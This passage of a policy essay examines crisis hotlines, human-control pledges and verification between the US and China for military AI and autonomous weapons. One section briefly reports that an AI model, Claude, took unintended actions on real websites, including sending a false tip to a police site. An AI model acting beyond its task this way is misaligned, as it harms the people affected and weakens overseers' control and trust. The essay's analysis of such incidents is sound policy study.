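The two governments could make the cause matter less by agreeing that each is responsible for whatever its machines do. China could still say that the boat had malfunctioned, but that would not excuse the breach, so China would have a reason to prevent malfunctions. If the Chinese navy then withdrew every boat of that type until it had fixed the fault, the Americans could see that it had given something up, which would be some evidence that the malfunction was real. Five similar "malfunctions" in a year near the same disputed reef would suggest that someone was ordering them. A yearly meeting like INCSEA's would be a good place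 to notice such a pattern, but it would not help a captain during an incident, when a gun is pointing at him.

Rules about conduct also don't cover software that isn't visible in an encounter. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026, its crew could not have known that the plan resulted from a chatbot's error.

### The promises of human control

The United States and China have twice promised to keep people in charge of military decisions. Biden and Xi made the first promise, which covered nuclear weapons, in Lima in November 2024. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described it as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks.

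An outsider could detect a missile launch but could not see who or what had approved it. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Perimeter that by most accounts could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

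The Lima promise may still be useful. CNAS argues that most nuclear states would sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already meant to do. A country that wants people to control its own weapons loses little by promising it, and would probably not automate them just because a rival had cheated. But a government that came to fear a first strike would kill its leaders might change its mind and want an automatic way to retaliate, and nobody outside would see the change.

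The 2026 promise covers more and is much less clear. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and his wording shifted as he spoke. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes all three versions. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

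These promises differ. The first would seem to rule out the automatic missile defences already on warships. The last would allow everything the patrol boat did in the example, and would prohibit very little, since people already decide on major operations. A person can also be involved without checking anything, as the Patriot operator was in 2003.

Chinese statements have been more general. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported that China's readout of the September talks had Xi telling Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi again called for human control in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither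 side had explained how the understanding would work. Until they do, neither can tell what would count as the other breaking it, let alone check whether that has happened.

### Proposals for verification

The most developed recent proposals concern computer chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues describe six ways to check on large AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Together they might detect a large training run that broke an agreed limit, or a powerful model that a country had put into wide use without an agreed safety evaluation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested.

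Even if all six worked, they would not help the destroyer's crew. They apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips, whereas the patrol boat's program may run on a computer the size of a suitcase. Inspectors might confirm how a country trained its largest models without learning whether its boats need permission to fire.

Governments could also publish how they test military AI without revealing what their systems can do. CNAS suggests this and notes that the United States already does something similar with its legal reviews of weapons. A published procedure would show that a military had thought about testing, but not that a particular boat had passed its tests. A rival might also learn from it how to build more reliable weapons, which would help prevent accidents but make the rival a stronger opponent in a war.

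An older proposal, made by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann in 2013, suits the patrol boat better. Militaries would keep a sealed record of each attack, including evidence that a person had approved it. A navy would make a digital fingerprint of the record at the time and could lodge the fingerprint with a third party. In a later dispute, the navy could open the record and use the fingerprint to prove that nobody had edited it. This could expose a story made up afterwards but not a record that was false from the start, and a navy could always refuse to open its files. No two rival navies are known to have tried the method. They could start with exercises, where opening the records would reveal fewer secrets.

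Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not ready for frontier models, and they want AI researchers to help lead work on new methods. For now, conduct at sea is much easier to verify than anything about the software behind it.

### When only a company knows

During the Cold War, governments reported on ships and missiles they owned, but companies own the frontier AI models. An AI incidents channel may therefore connect two governments when neither has heard about the incident.

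*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) makes this argument about the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a common model for the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centers in 1987. They are staffed offices with a secure link that is open day and night. The American and Russian centers use it to exchange short, formatted notices required by arms control agreements. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, sees merit in copying them. Agreeing on a format for the notices would force both governments to work out what to report and who should report it. A quick explanation could also be valuable if an AI agent broke into systems connected with a rival's nuclear forces.

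But in the nuclear case, the government that sent a notice was also responsible for the action and understood it. With AI, companies have the information. Al-Sayed notes that US regulation is light, that companies give the government access to their models voluntarily, and that some recent break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. She also worries that a channel between states would draw attention away from the companies' own responsibility for safety failures. She concludes that such a channel is "pointless" unless the companies are regulated.

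In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal. In one case, Fortune reported, Claude had sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government could have been unaware for those two months that it had an incident to explain.

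It still goes too far to call a channel "pointless", because the victim of a break-in may notice it before the company does. Beijing could then use the channel to ask whether the intrusion was deliberate, and Washington could ask the company. This would work only if American officials had the power to get a quick and truthful answer, so the objection supports regulation but doesn't rule out a channel in the meantime. Armed forces are also in a stronger position than other customers, because they run their own drones and can write a duty to report faults into the contract when they buy a model from a company.

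Reporting laws might close the gap Al-Sayed describes, and some already exist. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), since January 2026 California has required critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report them within 72 hours. Congress has passed no national equivalent. The California law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered the false police tip. Reports under it go to the state, so someone would still have to pass them to the officials who staff the channel.

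China requires faster reporting. Its national measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But the measures were not written for AI, and the duty to report seems to fall on whoever runs the damaged network. A Chinese developer whose model broke into a foreign company's computers might not have to report it.

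A 15-day reporting deadline could help a yearly review spot a dangerous pattern, but even 72 hours is far too long in a crisis that lasts six hours. A law meant to support a hotline would have to separately require companies to warn the national government at once when a model may have damaged a foreign military or government system, even if they do not yet know why. These early warnings would often be wrong or incomplete, and officials would have to decide how much to tell the other side before they knew the facts.

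## Whether the right parties are on the line

Even if a government learns immediately that its software has gone wrong, it can warn only the governments it has a link to, and the warning helps only if someone there takes the message.

### More than two rivals

In 1963 one link covered the main nuclear danger, because two governments held almost all the weapons. With more rivals, the number of links grows quickly. If every pair among n states wants its own link, the total is n(n − 1)/2, because each state needs n − 1 links and each link serves two states. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 links, and a tenth state would add nine more.

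*Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) lists publicly known links for ten of those 36 pairs. One of the ten, an Israeli-Russian line for the war in Syria, had "effectively ceased". Some gaps hardly matter, such as the one between Britain and France, which can reach each other without a special line. But the lack of any listed link between the United States and either Pakistan or North Korea might matter. Many more states could field autonomous weapons than nuclear ones, and connecting every pair among forty such states would take 780 links.

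Separate links also work badly when three states are in the same crisis. Suppose an Indian drone strays into Pakistan while Chinese troops are on alert in the Himalayas. India can tell Pakistan that the drone malfunctioned, and tell China the same on another line, but neither Pakistan nor China knows what the other has heard. If Pakistani officials then give China a different account, India may not find out until Chinese forces move.

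Allies add a further difficulty. Miller notes that the hotline's known uses have mostly concerned wars between other countries, as in 1967, when Johnson could not vouch for what Israel was doing. If a Philippine drone boat fired on a Chinese coast guard ship near a disputed reef, Washington could pass on a message, but it could not switch the boat off or say for certain why it fired. Taiwan is a worse case because it would be at the centre of the war that American and Chinese planners fear most, yet Beijing regards it as part of China and would be very unlikely to sign an agreement with it as an equal. Miller lists a hotline between China and Taiwan from 2015, but China cut off official contact the following year.

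### Bringing in more states

Other navies dealt with this during the Cold War by copying INCSEA. Britain signed its own agreement with Moscow in 1986, and West Germany, France, Canada, Italy and several others followed. Each agreement covered only encounters between one country's navy and the Soviet navy, so none applied to encounters with China. In 2014 the navies of 21 Pacific countries, including the United States, China, Japan and the Philippines, adopted a shared code of signals and safe conduct for unplanned encounters at sea. The code is voluntary and does not bind coast guards, which are involved in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea.

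Still, rules of the road are easier to extend to more countries than hotlines are. A captain who has learned to stay 500 metres from uncrewed vessels can do so whatever flag they fly, without new equipment for each country. An autonomous incidents agreement could therefore start with two navies and add others later.

The widest agreement on military AI so far is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. It calls for military AI to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was "notably absent" when 45 countries joined that November. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the declaration had 54 endorsers by March 2024, and they planned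 three working groups to carry out its ten measures.

The declaration mostly covers what each military should do at home, such as testing its systems and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. It has no procedure for an incident between two countries. According to Just Security, work on it also stopped, at least for now, when the US administration changed in 2025.

A parallel series of summits on military AI, started by the Netherlands, has lost support too. About sixty countries endorsed the document from each of the first two summits. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, counted only 35 endorsing countries at the third, in Spain in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The final number was 40 of the 85 states that attended, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026). *Artificial intelligence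 and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the United States and Russia had also voted against a UN resolution on military AI in December 2025, which 167 states supported.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle-sized powers to continue the summits without worrying much about whether Washington and Beijing take part. That could give smaller militaries useful advice on testing and training, and it might prevent some accidents, but it would do little to help in a clash between American and Chinese drones.

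The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes CATALINK, a design for a single crisis link among all the nuclear-armed states. Leaders would write text messages on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker would choose a route for each message, and a permanently active radio network would relay it if ordinary communications had failed. Nine states would need nine connections to the shared system instead of 36 separate links. Each state would build its own equipment from suppliers it trusts, using published designs, so that nobody had to rely on a rival's hardware.

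The idea dates from at least May 2020, when the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) presented it as an addition to existing hotlines. Six years later, the developers have prototype code and Swiss and German backing but are still seeking support from nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) calls the system "a blueprint".

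The same publication describes an exercise in Geneva in February 2026, in which participants played four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose undersea cables and military communications had failed. As the failures mounted, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Some tried to communicate through social media and public speeches, which raised new doubts about what to believe. The findings suggest that a crisis with four parties quickly becomes confusing when communications fail. However, they are preliminary and come from an organisation that promotes CATALINK, and the published account does not describe a second group playing the same crisis with a working link.

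Even if completed, CATALINK would leave out Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, because it is meant for nuclear-armed states. It would also take minutes to carry a message, which is fast enough for leaders but too slow for combat between autonomous systems. Leaders might prefer a private two-party line anyway, since it is easier to admit a mistake to one rival than to eight governments.

### Whether China answers

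The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link, but American officials have often found nobody willing to talk. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, set out the record:

| Event | What happened when the United States made contact |
|---|---|
| 1999: NATO aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
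| 2001: a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio requests to return it, then ignored them |
| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart on the defence link and reassured him |
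| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call on the defence link |

The 2001 collision shows slow diplomacy more than a broken link, because the unanswered call came from the ambassador in Beijing, though people often cite it as a hotline failure. The 2023 refusal is a much clearer example of hotline failure. American officials thought the defence link existed for exactly that sort of event, and the Chinese ministry replied that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks. The 2016 case is the closest to an AI incident because the vehicle was uncrewed, and the defence link seems to have played no part in it.

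Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations, the best known being that Chinese leaders see crisis links as "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, American commanders will send more ships and aircraft close to China if they know that a phone call can smooth over a collision. Beijing wants those patrols to end, and it suspects that rules for conducting them safely would make them look legitimate.

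The claim that communication links encourage American patrols near China has some merit, but probably not much. The United States kept up its patrols through years in which China often did not answer, so the links can hardly be the main reason for them. Still, whether Beijing believes the claim matters more than whether it is true. If it does, a message that an American drone near the Chinese coast has malfunctioned will sound like a request to excuse the drone's presence.

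Another explanation is that Chinese officials wait to speak until the leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows down from the top, and a junior officer who talked to Americans on his own initiative could be accused of foreign influence. Chinese strategists have also written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick reassuring call would waste such a chance.

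If the only trouble were that officials lacked permission to speak, China would answer late, as it did in 2001, but in 2023 it turned down a call outright. The 2020 success fits better with the idea that Beijing talks when it fears an imminent attack and keeps quiet when it has a grievance to use. In that case, China might well answer if it mistook a large American drone exercise for an attack. It would be less likely to answer after a single drone had damaged a Chinese ship, which is the situation that proponents of AI hotlines usually have in mind.

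### The case for routine contact

Some of this depends on how the link is designed. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text link that lets the receiving office confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. A duty officer could do that without deciding anything, and Washington would at least know that the warning had arrived.

They also recommend regular, low-profile meetings between designated officials. The United States and China held such talks from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit in 1971, although neither recognised the other's government. The talks were reportedly little more than "structured shouting matches", yet they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points. Unofficial contacts also helped in 2020 by alerting the Pentagon to Beijing's fears before Milley called. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly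 want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

Routine exchanges can continue even when relations are very bad. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine. A clerk can send a notice in a fixed format without anyone deciding whether relations are good enough to send it. But China has usually suspended routine military contacts during a crisis, so regular meetings may stop just when they are most useful. Freeman and McFarland therefore prefer meetings that are low-profile enough that cancelling them would not serve as a political signal.

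No crisis call between the two militaries in 2025 or 2026 has become public. Their officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. The AI incidents channel and the planned military memorandum would add to the many existing links, but neither changes who in Beijing may answer.

### How little evidence there is

In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, then US defence secretary, called the Washington-Moscow hotline "invaluable in major crises". His department ran it, and most of the messages needed to check his claim are still secret. As with INCSEA, better relations may also explain some of the apparent benefit.

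The case closest to a test with a malfunctioning weapon came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had several communication links, but India reportedly did not use the military hotline, and it explained the accident publicly only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, so the case shows only that two nuclear-armed rivals can get through one harmless accident without a call. The outcome might have been very different if the missile had carried a warhead or a second one had followed.

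Researchers could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by running the same simulated crisis many times, giving half the teams a working link, and comparing how often each group goes to war. This would be more informative than counting hotlines, even though the players do not face real generals or voters. At present, the main argument for hotlines is that they are cheap and a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a small chance of stopping one is worth the money.

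### Armed groups and criminals

INCSEA worked partly because each navy had ships that it wanted the other to treat well. An armed group with a few drones has no fleet to protect, and some groups would welcome a war between their enemies. Two governments also cannot keep the technology from such groups. Shoker and colleagues note that some AI models already run on mobile phones, and that export controls on chips can slow but not stop the spread of large ones.

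On 21 August 2025, attackers in the Colombian region of Antioquia used a drone to bring down a police helicopter on a mission to clear coca crops. At least twelve officers died. President Gustavo Petro first blamed the Gulf Clan, a drug-trafficking organisation, and later said that dissidents from the former FARC guerrilla army were responsible. Nothing suggests that the drone was autonomous, but Petro still named the wrong group at first, even though his own police were at the scene.

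In the same month, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal also used it to help decide which files to take and how to word the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts. This kind of work used to take a team, and a victim who saw only the break-in might have suspected an intelligence service.

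One rival may blame the other for an attack by a third party. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off. The 1971 accidents agreement partly addressed this risk by requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any "unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war, whoever had caused it. A government can similarly use a hotline today to say that a drone or cyberattack was not its own.

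A secure link also helps expose impostors. In November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, someone posing as India's foreign minister phoned the president of Pakistan and threatened war. The newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan put its forces on high alert before diplomats established that the call was a hoax. AI makes such impersonation easier. Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology's Geneva workshop discussed forged video and audio of leaders, and wanted every crisis message to carry cryptographic proof of its sender.

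A message can be false even when its sender is verified, as the Mumbai attack also shows. The gunmen belonged to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan. Pakistani officials at first denied any link with their country, then acknowledged in early 2009 that part of the planning had taken place there. Indian officials had little reason to believe the denial, since a guilty government would have said the same thing. The two countries later agreed to set up a hotline on terrorism, but the plan stalled, and Walker and Facini could not establish whether the line ever opened.

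A denial is more credible when the government making it also does something an accomplice would not, such as arresting suspects, letting the other side question them, or handing over records showing who had rented a server. For an AI-assisted attack, the most useful records may belong to a company, which the government would first have to persuade or compel to release them. These steps take days or weeks, so the government can only send a denial over the link on the first night, when the pressure to retaliate is probably greatest.

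Governments can also accept duties that concern people outside their armed forces. The May 1973 protocol to INCSEA, a modest precedent, barred each side's warships and aircraft from aiming weapons at the other's non-military ships in mock attacks or dropping objects near them in a dangerous way. The two governments also agreed to tell non-military ships about the agreement's safety provisions. These duties fell on the governments, and the protocol did not make Moscow responsible for the conduct of Soviet trawlers.

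An AI agreement would have to go further. Each government could promise to investigate when the other reports an attack from its territory, to stop the attack if it can, and to report back by a set date. This works better than a denial when the origin is disputed, because the victim only has to show that the attack passed through a particular country, not that a government ordered it. The victim can then see whether that country helps. But an attacker can route traffic through servers in several countries, and the duty then falls on governments that had nothing to do with the attack and may know less about it than the victim does.

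A government can promise only to try to stop groups that no government controls. Colombia was already trying to stop the fighters in Antioquia, and they were killing its police. Two rivals who both fear such groups could still tell each other about stolen drones and planned attacks, and agree in advance to exchange evidence before either retaliates. Waiting for that evidence would also give a government that had secretly sponsored the attack time to hide its part, so the victim would need to be free to defend itself in the meantime.
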